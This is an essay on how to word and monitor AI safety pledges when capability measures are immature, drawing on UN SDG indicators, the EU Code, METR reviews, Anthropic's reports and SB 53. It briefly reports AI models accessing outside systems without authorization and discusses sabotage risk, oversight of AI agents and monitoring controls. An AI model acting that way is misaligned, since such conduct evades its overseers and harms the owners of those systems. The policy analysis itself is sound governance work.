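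Commercial pressure is also stronger in AI. Governments had reasons to avoid embarrassing figures, such as those on inequality, but a bad SDG figure rarely had serious consequences for them. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay a product, and it usually designs the test, runs it and interprets the result. It can get a low score without cheating, by making little effort to draw out the model's capabilities.

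Partial coverage is also less useful for a safety pledge. An indicator can reach Tier I when only half of the countries in each region produce data, because data from half of the countries can show a lot about world poverty. Under a safety pledge, assessments have to catch every dangerous model. Suppose an assessment catches a dangerous model 95% of the time (an invented figure) and companies build 20 such models. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

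Of the differences between the SDGs and AI, speed is the hardest to get around. The UN first sorted its indicators into tiers in the spring of 2016 and emptied Tier III in March 2020, about four years later. METR estimates that AI time horizons now double every 3.6 months. Four years at that rate would mean about 13 doublings, or growth of roughly 10,000 times, though the trend may well not last that long. Even at seven months per doubling, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, time horizons would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. At the current pace, they would grow about tenfold between meetings of a committee that met once a year, as the UN Statistical Commission does.

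Four years is probably much longer than an AI method needs, though, because AI involves far fewer parties. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers obligations that its lead drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The SDG record is therefore better evidence of what delays a method than of how quickly one could be developed for AI. It offers almost no guidance on protecting people until a method exists, because no company's product release ever depended on an SDG indicator.

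### Six rules for the wording

Each promise should carry a label that shows how mature its measure is. The UN's tiers did this for every indicator, so anyone could count the 88 missing methods and track the number as it fell to zero. But some agencies claimed a higher tier than they had earned, and some countries may have treated a low tier as an excuse not to report. Both problems would be worse in AI, so someone other than the developer should confirm the label, and a low rating should never weaken the promise. Signatories of the EU Code already have to estimate when they will have a model above the highest risk tier they have reached so far. They could print that date beside the date they expect the method to be ready. If a company expects the capability in eight months and the method in eighteen, readers can see that it needs a plan for the ten months in between.

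The pledge should also name a custodian for the measure and fund its work. Under the Millennium Development Goals, responsibility for an indicator was often only implicit. The SDG process gave custodians explicit duties, including developing the method and checking estimates with countries, and the IAEG-SDGs found that this clarity improved cooperation after some early friction. However, most of the funding that agencies expected never came. UN agencies were measuring countries, not themselves, so an AI custodian should likewise not be the developer. The pledge could use the EU Code's definition of independence, under which an evaluator may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. This makes funding difficult because developers have most of the money, but they could pay fixed sums in advance into a common fund so that no payment depends on a result.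 A government office could do the job instead if it had enough staff. The Code's drafters warned in 2025 that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

Signatories should set the criteria for an acceptable method before any method exists. For about a year, UN agencies had to guess what the expert group would accept, and Gennari suspected that some methods approved early would have failed the later criteria. AI developers have an even stronger motive to approve a convenient test. They can set the criteria early without choosing the tests. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them. A criterion such as reproducibility does not go out of date in this way. The UN's requirement of pilots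 in five countries has little use here, but signatories could require that a method give the same answers when two teams with separate staff and funding apply it to the same models, and that it detect the capability in a model already known to have it.

A deadline did little to speed up the UN's technical work, but it forced the expert group to decide what to do about the 17 indicators that were stuck. AI pledges need deadlines too, but much shorter ones. The Code's drafters suggested reviewing it about every two years, which at the current pace would allow almost seven doublings between reviews. Because the capability may arrive before a set date, the deadline should be a date or a warning sign in a model's results, whichever comes sooner. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, sets a four-week limit. A developer that cannot confirm within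 that time that its security matches its model's capabilities halts frontier development until it can.

Any proxy used until the measure exists should expire. The UN had no such rule, and renewable energy capacity became the lasting indicator for a target about scientific and technological capacity. Expiry matters more in AI because models so quickly become too capable for the tests. A proxy could lapse on a fixed date, or once models succeed on nearly all of its tasks. But expiry only helps if the pledge also sets out what happens next. Under the EU Code, for example, a developer may skip parts of the risk assessment if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". If the reference model loses that status, the developer must find another within six months or complete everything it skipped.

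Nobody should be able to delete or reword a promise quietly. The UN made its 2020 changes in public, but it classed one that made an indicator less demanding as a minor refinement. Some AI developers already keep fairly good records. The EU Code requires a changelog explaining how and why a company has changed its framework, and Anthropic keeps its old policies online, several of them with marked-up comparisons. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives goals Anthropic has completed or altered, with their original wording and target dates. One goal, with a target date of January 1, 2027, was for Anthropic to become at least as good as its outside bounty hunters at finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards. Anthropic recorded it as complete on October 6, 2026.

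Recording changes does not stop a company from weakening a promise just before it applies. Anthropic publicly logged its 2025 changes to its promise about ASL-4 tests and to its security standard, and critics could do little about either. A pledge should require public notice of any change, perhaps 90 days in advance, and keep the old wording in force for models already in training.

### The default clause

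These rules don't specify what the developer must do while no measurement method exists. The pledge must specify this in its default clause, which covers missing or inconclusive measurements.

For the SDGs, the default was to replace or delete an indicator that nobody could measure. This did little immediate harm, because the target remained and the indicator had not imposed a duty on any government. It also let statisticians stop working on the figure. In an AI pledge, however, the measurement often determines whether a safeguard applies, so dropping the measurement can mean dropping the safeguard too.

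Loose wording can have the same effect as a deletion. The table compares a promise to act if a model reaches a threshold with a promise to act until someone rules out that the model has reached it.

| What the evidence shows | "If the model reaches the threshold" | "Until we rule the threshold out" |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the capability | Safeguard applies | Safeguard applies |
| The model lacks the capability | No safeguard | No safeguard |
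| Nobody can tell | No safeguard | Safeguard applies |

The two promises differ only in the last row, but the most important disputes so far have been about cases like it. METR chose the stricter promise for its template. A developer that adopts the template must apply the safeguards if a model has a dangerous capability or if the developer "cannot establish reasonably strong evidence" that it does not. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must halt.

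No developer can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the clause needs a lower standard of evidence. METR's method is to find easier tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could almost certainly do, and show that this model fails them. The developer has to try as hard to make the model succeed as a thief with a copy of it might, for example by retraining it or giving it better tools. For models well behind the frontier, the Frontier Model Forum considers it usually enough to compare them with a model already judged safe. Neither approach works once a model passes the easier tasks and outperforms every earlier model, and the default could then apply indefinitely.

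Applying a safeguard without knowing whether it is needed is acceptable if the burden is small enough. Anthropic has kept its extra biological safeguards in place without ever settling whether Claude Opus 4 needed them. It took a similar approach to sabotage, where a model secretly works against its developer. In February 2026, it published a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, although it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold that required one. It had already promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Writing a report is a fairly light duty, so Anthropic lost little by not waiting for proof that it was necessary.

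A default is much harder to keep if nobody knows how to build the safeguard it requires, because it then amounts to a pause of unknown length. Anthropic rewrote its policy when it faced that prospect. Drafters can reduce this risk by layering the safeguards. Those the developer already has apply immediately. More expensive ones apply if the measurement method misses its deadline or the evidence becomes more worrying, and the developer pauses only if those are not enough.

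### "State of the art", process duties and safety cases

*The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, describes a dilemma in writing AI rules. Very specific rules can be obsolete before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. One common solution is to require the "state of the art". The EU Code defines this as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond what providers already accept as best practice. Developers can use less advanced methods if these can "conclusively" rule a risk out.

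With this wording, the standard rises as tests improve, without anyone having to amend the text. A company that relied on a 2025 test in 2027 might well fall short. But the state of the art can be poor. The best available test for manipulation may miss most of what matters, and a developer that used it would still meet the standard.

The Code is more demanding about risk tiers. Signatories must define measurable tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They may use a different kind of criterion where tiers are unsuitable, but only for other risks. None of the four has an agreed measure. The Code defines some narrower terms better. For example, it describes an outside attacker as comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

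The Code also has a default of sorts, since on a natural reading an inconclusive result is not enough for a release. Signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin for weaknesses in their tests. If they look for qualified outside evaluators and find none, they must count this as added uncertainty. However, each developer writes its own criteria and makes the determination itself. It is too early to tell how strictly the European Commission will enforce this, because its enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has suggested that the chapter may also shape expectations outside the EU.

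A developer can also promise to follow a process, which requires no measure of danger. Under the EU Code, evaluators should have enough time, and the drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most risks. The company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples from each relevant test. These steps are easy to verify, but a company could take all of them and still release a dangerous model, much as a government can have a good migration policy that its border guards ignore. Process duties are useful while danger cannot yet be measured, as long as the pledge also restricts what the developer may do after a bad or unclear result.

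A pledge can require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators have long required safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. For example, an AI developer might argue that its model will not significantly help novices make a biological weapon, because the model fails at some essential steps while filters block nearly all requests about the others. Each part of the argument needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can concentrate on the weakest part. Under METR's template, a developer needs a safety case before it trains a leading model further, and a third party must approve the safety case.

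Anthropic's recommendations to the industry rest on a similar idea, the "strong argument" for safety, but the company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Someone still has to judge how much evidence a safety case needs, but that judgment can cover everything known about the model instead of one test score. Safety cases probably work best when a safeguard applies by default until the developer uses one to persuade an independent reviewer that the safeguard is unnecessary.

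### What precaution costs

Precaution wastes money when the danger turns out to be absent. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of the safeguard, the probability of danger and the harm at stake. In an invented example, tests of a new model are inconclusive, and experts think there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without a safeguard would cause $2 billion of expected harm, for example through a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The safeguard would cost $50 million and prevent 80% of the harm. A pause would cost $2 billion and prevent all of it.

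| What the developer does | Expected cost of precaution ($ million) | Expected harm ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the model without the safeguard | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Applies the safeguard by default | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Pauses | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Runs a perfect, free test and applies the safeguard only if needed | 5 | 40 | 45 |

The default more than halves the total cost, even though the safeguard is unnecessary nine times out of ten. It is better than an unprotected release whenever the probability of danger is above about 3%, which is 50 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000). On these numbers, the pause is a very poor choice. It would be better than the safeguard only if the expected harm from a dangerous, unprotected model were above $97.5 billion, almost 50 times the assumed figure. A pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 could cost far more than that, so for the worst risks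 the best choice depends on probabilities that nobody knows well.

The last row shows why a default encourages better tests. A developer that must apply the safeguard until it rules out the danger would save $45 million on average from a perfect test. If it had to act only after someone proved the danger, the same test would cost it $5 million on average, because without the test it would never have to pay for the safeguard. These figures leave out any harm the developer would have to pay for, but most of the harm would fall on other people.

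A default clause may also make companies less willing to sign. Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments appeal to people who doubt the danger because they expect the promise to require little of them. A default clause would require them to act from the start, until someone rules out the danger they doubt. Some would refuse to sign, and others would probably push for vaguer wording, as the diplomats did. Drafters can reduce this resistance by filling the first layer with safeguards that most companies already use. Governments can also make refusal less attractive. For instance, developers do not have to sign the EU Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. A pledge with a default clause would still probably get fewer signatures, but that seems acceptable if most of the companies that refuse had expected never to have to do anything.

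The objection about competitors is harder to answer. If one company accepts expensive safeguards and its rivals do not, customers can switch to a rival and the danger remains. Anthropic addresses this in its policy with commitments that depend on what other developers do. If Anthropic clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will at least match their protections. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. These commitments therefore add another condition that is hard to measure, and Anthropic has no firm duty to delay when the evidence about its rivals is unclear.

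It would be better to make the cheap safeguards unconditional and let only the most expensive ones depend on what competitors do. Companies sometimes move first. Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause protects people only as long as the company's leaders choose to continue it. A clause in the pledge would at least require them to explain publicly why they were ending it.

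### A worked clause on automated AI research

The example below applies these rules to AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold, a doubled rate of progress, comes from Anthropic, but the dates, numbers and other terms are invented.

1. **Promise.** The developer will apply the safeguards in point 6 unless the custodian has ruled out that the developer's AI progress is at least twice the baseline rate. The baseline is the fastest rate it sustained over three model generations before AI contributed much to its research.
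2. **State of the measure.** No agreed method exists on January 1, 2027, when this pledge takes effect.
3. **Custodian and deadline.** An independent evaluator will deliver a method by June 30, 2027. The developer pays for the work in advance and gives the evaluator the records it needs.
4. **Acceptable method.** Two separate teams apply the method to the same records, and each gives an estimate with a 90% range. The custodian rules out a doubling only if both ranges are entirely below 2. A result is valid for three months.
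5. **Interim proxy.** Until the method is ready, the custodian tracks the time horizons of the developer's models. A doubling time below three months is a warning. The proxy expires on June 30, 2027, or once the models succeed on nearly all of the tasks.
6. **Default.** From the first day, the developer logs all its AI development work and tests each model for misaligned behavior before using it internally. After a warning, or once the proxy expires, it also needs the custodian to approve a safety case before each larger training run. This second duty stops while a valid result rules out a doubling.
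7. **Changes.** The developer gives 90 days' public notice of any change, with reasons, and keeps the old text online. Looser wording does not apply to models already in training.

The promise is simpler than Anthropic's in that any doubling of the rate of progress counts, whereas Anthropic also asks whether it is plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling. A company that doubled its rate by buying far more computing power would therefore need approval too, although it could explain this in its safety case. Like Anthropic's current policy, the clause does not count AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half the baseline rate without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to the baseline, then AI has doubled the company's speed, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided in July 2026 that such a case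 would not cross its threshold, and remarked that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Excluding these cases also means that the custodian does not have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

If the method is ready on time, the clause is easy to apply. Suppose that in June the two teams estimate progress at 1.3 and 1.4 times the baseline, and neither range goes above 1.8. The custodian rules out a doubling, so the developer keeps its logs and tests but needs no approval for its next training run. With estimates of 2.4 and 2.6, it would need approval. Either way, the teams must measure again within three months, because at the current pace time horizons grow by almost 80% in that time.

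Now suppose the method is late because the teams cannot agree on how to count progress. The proxy still expires on June 30, so the developer can no longer rely on its reassuring readings and needs approval before its next larger training run. This applies even if the custodian caused the delay. That may seem unfair, but excusing the developer would give it a reason to hand over its records slowly. The safety case gives the developer a way to continue. It might argue, for example, that AI agents cannot change its training code without human review and that its logs would reveal an attempt. The UN's approach to stuck indicators would have been to replace or delete the threshold at this point.

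METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, is an example of an ambiguous result. Anthropic's own statements that month also seemed to conflict. On November 9, it published a safety report concluding that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company declared that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Under the worked clause, nobody would have to choose between them. METR's range extends to 3, so it does not rule out a doubling, and the developer would need approval for its next larger training run.

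However, a range that wide might not narrow for years. The developer would then need approval for every larger run and might press to rewrite the clause. Anthropic has suggested that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding duties. For instance, signatories could set a threshold on the share of changes to a company's training code that no person has reviewed. The custodian could calculate that share from the logs the clause already requires.

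## How can a pledge be monitored while its measure is immature?

Someone monitoring a safety pledge can check the developer's conduct, such as whether it ran the test, switched on the filter and published the report. They can also check the outcome, which is whether the model is below the threshold. Without an agreed measurement method, only conduct is easy to check, so most monitoring of AI pledges today covers that.

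Checking whether a company ran a test it promised is still useful. Skipping the test breaks the pledge whatever the result would have been, and an outsider with the right records can prove that the company skipped it.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 on what the companies had published about their own behavior by the end of 2024.

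The eight commitments covered subjects such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), protecting model weights and labeling AI-generated content. None came with criteria for deciding whether a company had kept it, so the researchers used the commitments' own wording to divide each one into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 30. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

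The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%, or 4 of 30. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. That commitment had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points in total, but they earned about eight. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any.

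Those zeros are hard to interpret. A company may guard its weights badly, or it may guard them well and say little to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept commitments without publishing evidence, and only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether signing changed a company's behavior.

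Nearly all the indicators assess companies' conduct. A company gets full marks for red-teaming if both its staff and outsiders attacked its models and covered the listed risks, whatever they found. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be sufficient, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require a public report after a set period, such as six months. The last two are easy to adopt now, but specifying sufficient evidence is harder for a dangerous capability because experts don't yet agree on what it would be.

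### What METR could see at Anthropic

In August 2026, METR took on the question of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which no amount of public documentation could have answered. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR's list of what it received, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes data on both main stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

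Some of the most useful information was very simple, such as the date each model became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Outsiders usually track progress by product launches, so they miss models that a company uses internally but has not released.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before rested partly on the company's internal capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up but called this judgment substantially uncertain.

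Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work, estimating in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. A monitor that had relied on the polls would have learned how productive people felt, but little about how fast the models were improving.

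Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped one planned check, on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, partway through and before METR had reached any conclusion.

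### Two risk reports that METR criticized

Anthropic was less confident in the private version of its August risk report, which METR read, than in the public one. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

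Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it presented an uncertain estimate as a firm "no" where the answer mattered most. Someone who checked only whether the company had published its report would have found nothing wrong.

In May, METR (2026) had found different faults in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

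Anthropic had based part of its case on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR criticized the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. The error did not change METR's view of the overall risk, but in a small survey a single answer can matter. If nine researchers in a hypothetical survey say that a model could not replace them and a tenth does not reply, "none of ten" sounds more reassuring than "none of the nine who answered".

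METR's access and freedom to publish have varied a lot between reviews. In September, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 whose text Anthropic had been able to edit. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report under different terms.

| METR's work, 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
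|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days of access to the model | It could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | It could redact any part or veto publication, but did neither |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | It could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

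Each of these is called "independent", but the word alone does not show how much they differ. The right to disclose redactions was probably the most valuable improvement, because it lets readers see how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

### The figures that Anthropic proposes to publish

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI companies regularly publish three measurements of their own development. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company also described its methods so that other companies could use them.

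The first measurement is the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI leads. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August, the headline figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The second is how well people can oversee AI agents on the company's systems and intervene in what they do. This is difficult because one agent may hand dozens of tasks to others. The third is how the company allocates its computing power.

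Raters have to use a lot of judgment in deciding who "leads" a project. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs forty experiments, and the researcher decides which result to pursue. One rater might credit the researcher and another might credit Claude. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, a rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss, but the percentages themselves are much less certain than the direction of change. Anthropic could let outsiders rate a random sample of the same projects and publish how often their ratings match those of its models.

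Computing power is easier to count, and Anthropic called it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Dividing it into categories still takes judgment, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic plans for outside evaluators from several organizations to monitor these measurements. An obvious place to start would be the check on computing power that Anthropic dropped during METR's visit.

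### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies have promised to bring in outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The last column of the table lists what each layer leaves undecided.

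| Layer | What companies should do | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Which tests to use, and which results are too dangerous |
| Internal checks | Have a team verify that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Whether a control that works as intended is strong enough |
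| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working | The standard that the auditor applies |
| Board oversight | Have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes problems | What the committee must do when the evidence is unclear |

This structure is sensible because a team that builds a filter may not want to look hard for its failures, and managers find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to the board. But the upper three layers all depend on the first. If a company chooses a weak test for biological risk, the internal team can confirm that the test ran, the auditor can confirm that the team checked, and the board can receive an accurate report, even though the test shows very little.

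One promise in the accord does concern an outcome, that companies should ensure their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Someone can discover a break-in, so a company can visibly fail to keep this promise. By the time of the signing, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed outside systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. A year without reports would be harder to interpret, because break-ins might have gone unnoticed.

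The accord created no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

### What can an auditor certify without a standard?

An auditor can certify that a control exists and that the company uses it. Suppose a company gives every new model 200 biology questions before release. The auditor can confirm from the logs that the company tested the right version, recorded the score correctly and sent it to the board, but can't tell from them whether a low score means that novices using the model would fail in a laboratory.

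Financial auditors can judge a company's accounts because accounting standards define terms such as revenue. When they cannot get enough evidence, they issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a formal statement that they are unable to judge. AI auditors need an equivalent. They could report separately on whether the company followed its procedures and on whether those procedures are good enough to support its safety claim. For most dangerous capabilities, auditors today would often have to say that they cannot tell whether the procedures are good enough. If they could only pass or fail a company, many would probably pass it for following its procedures, and customers would assume that the model was safe.

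The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies. Such standards can make audits more consistent, but companies that write the standards for their own audits may choose steps that are easy to complete.

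Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing companies' claims about losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that these claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and researchers with no stake in AI profits could reach their own conclusions.

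This argument is persuasive about outcomes, but a board still needs to know about conduct, such as whether a filter was on. Checking conduct and investigating outcomes also need different people. An auditor can work through a checklist of controls, while an investigator may need months to figure out which question to ask.

### What SB 53 can enforce

California's SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published framework. The law sets no capability thresholds of its own, so each developer must comply with whatever it wrote. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

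The state can therefore enforce a promise only as far as its wording allows. Suppose a developer promises to run a named test before every release and publish the score within 30 days. To show a violation, the attorney general needs the release date and proof that the score is missing. Suppose the developer instead promises to keep biological risk "sufficiently low". This promise covers much more, but the state would find it far harder to enforce. The attorney general would have to persuade a court that the risk was too high, using measurements that experts dispute, while the developer's own experts testified that its judgment was reasonable.

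OpenAI's dispute with its critics over "long-range autonomy" shows what could happen when a pledge's measure is immature. A court could decide what the framework meant, but probably long after the model's release.

A law of this kind may also encourage vagueness. A company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its promises or by writing promises that nobody can prove it broke, and its lawyers may well prefer the second option. The law limits this somewhat by requiring developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but a description can meet that requirement without including a number. The ban on misleading statements could be more useful than the duty to comply, because a company's internal documents may show that it knew more than it told the public.

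Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further than the California and New York laws by also requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. That would make it easier to see how a developer had interpreted its own vague wording. Outsiders currently need a leak, a lawsuit or the company's cooperation to find out.

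### What a monitor should do

The monitor should calculate the important figures itself. Governments graded themselves when they filled in the UN's survey on migration policy, and Anthropic's models do something similar when they rate how much research Claude leads. Developers have to supply the data, since nobody else has it, but someone else should calculate the result and write the sentence that the public reads. The wording mattered as much as the arithmetic in August, when Anthropic and METR both had figures close to two but only one of them told readers so.

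Results need more categories than "yes" and "no". In the study by Wang and colleagues, a company got a zero both when it had published nothing and when its documents were too weak. Anthropic's survey had the same problem when a missing answer was counted as a negative one. A monitor should distinguish thresholds that a model has crossed from those it has not, and both from those where the test was inconclusive, never took place, or produced a result that the developer withheld. The headline finding should also include any range. AP (2026) summarized METR's assessment by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Journalists are more likely to keep a range if it is part of the finding they quote.

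The UN published the tier of every SDG indicator, and a public register could do the same for AI measures. Companies would still label the measures in their own pledges, while the register would show how each measure was developing across the industry. Four of its first entries might look like this:

| Measure | Latest result | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's data | Other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |
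| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models | Raters may disagree about who is leading |
| Anthropic's allocation of computing power | A snapshot from September 2026 | Anthropic | METR's planned check did not go ahead |
| Companies' protection of model weights | 17% on average at the end of 2024 | Wang and colleagues | It counts public evidence of protection, which may differ from actual security |

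The register should keep old entries and their dates, so that anyone can see whether an AI company's "early" measure is still early two years later.

Monitoring also needs a fixed schedule, because otherwise a company can report when it is convenient or delay a difficult report. If the dates are published, outsiders can see when a report is late. The dates also have to be close together, because AI capabilities change quickly. METR's review of the August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15 but appeared on November 5, almost four months later. By METR's latest estimate of the trend, AI time horizons doubled in that time.

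Short intervals have a drawback too. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months led its teams to repeat tests instead of improving them. One solution is for the monitor to update a few figures every three months from data the company already collects, and to do a deeper assessment and try to improve the measures twice a year. If a warning sign appears, the monitor should do the next deep assessment early. The timetable should start when most employees get access to a model, since a model can speed up research or cause damage well before its release.

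### Secrecy

Anthropic has a serious reason for keeping some evidence secret. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If so, publishing them would worsen the risk METR was measuring. Publishing a detailed biology test might also help an attacker.

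Outside evaluators can also lose secrets, so each one that receives a company's data adds another place to protect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to paid AI services in March and probed its systems in May. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the company's own systems. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Secrecy is a weaker reason to let the company alone decide what to redact. A rule that protects a training method can also hide an embarrassing estimate, and readers cannot tell which has happened. A second evaluator with full access could check whether the redactions fit their stated purpose. Governments could also see the full evidence in confidence,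 and Mowshowitz has endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

Even a heavily redacted report can help outsiders monitor a pledge. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, although it cited its expectations for future models.

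### Cost and the auditors' independence

Deep assessments take a lot of skilled work, but they cost little by the industry's standards. METR's assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. If each of the accord's six signatories had an assessment of this size for each of four risks twice a year, the 48 assessments would take 1,320 person-weeks, or roughly 29 people working 46 weeks a year. At $500,000 per person, an invented figure, they would cost about $14 million a year. By comparison, OpenAI alone was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September. Laboratory trials would add considerably to the total, and smaller developers might need help to pay for them.

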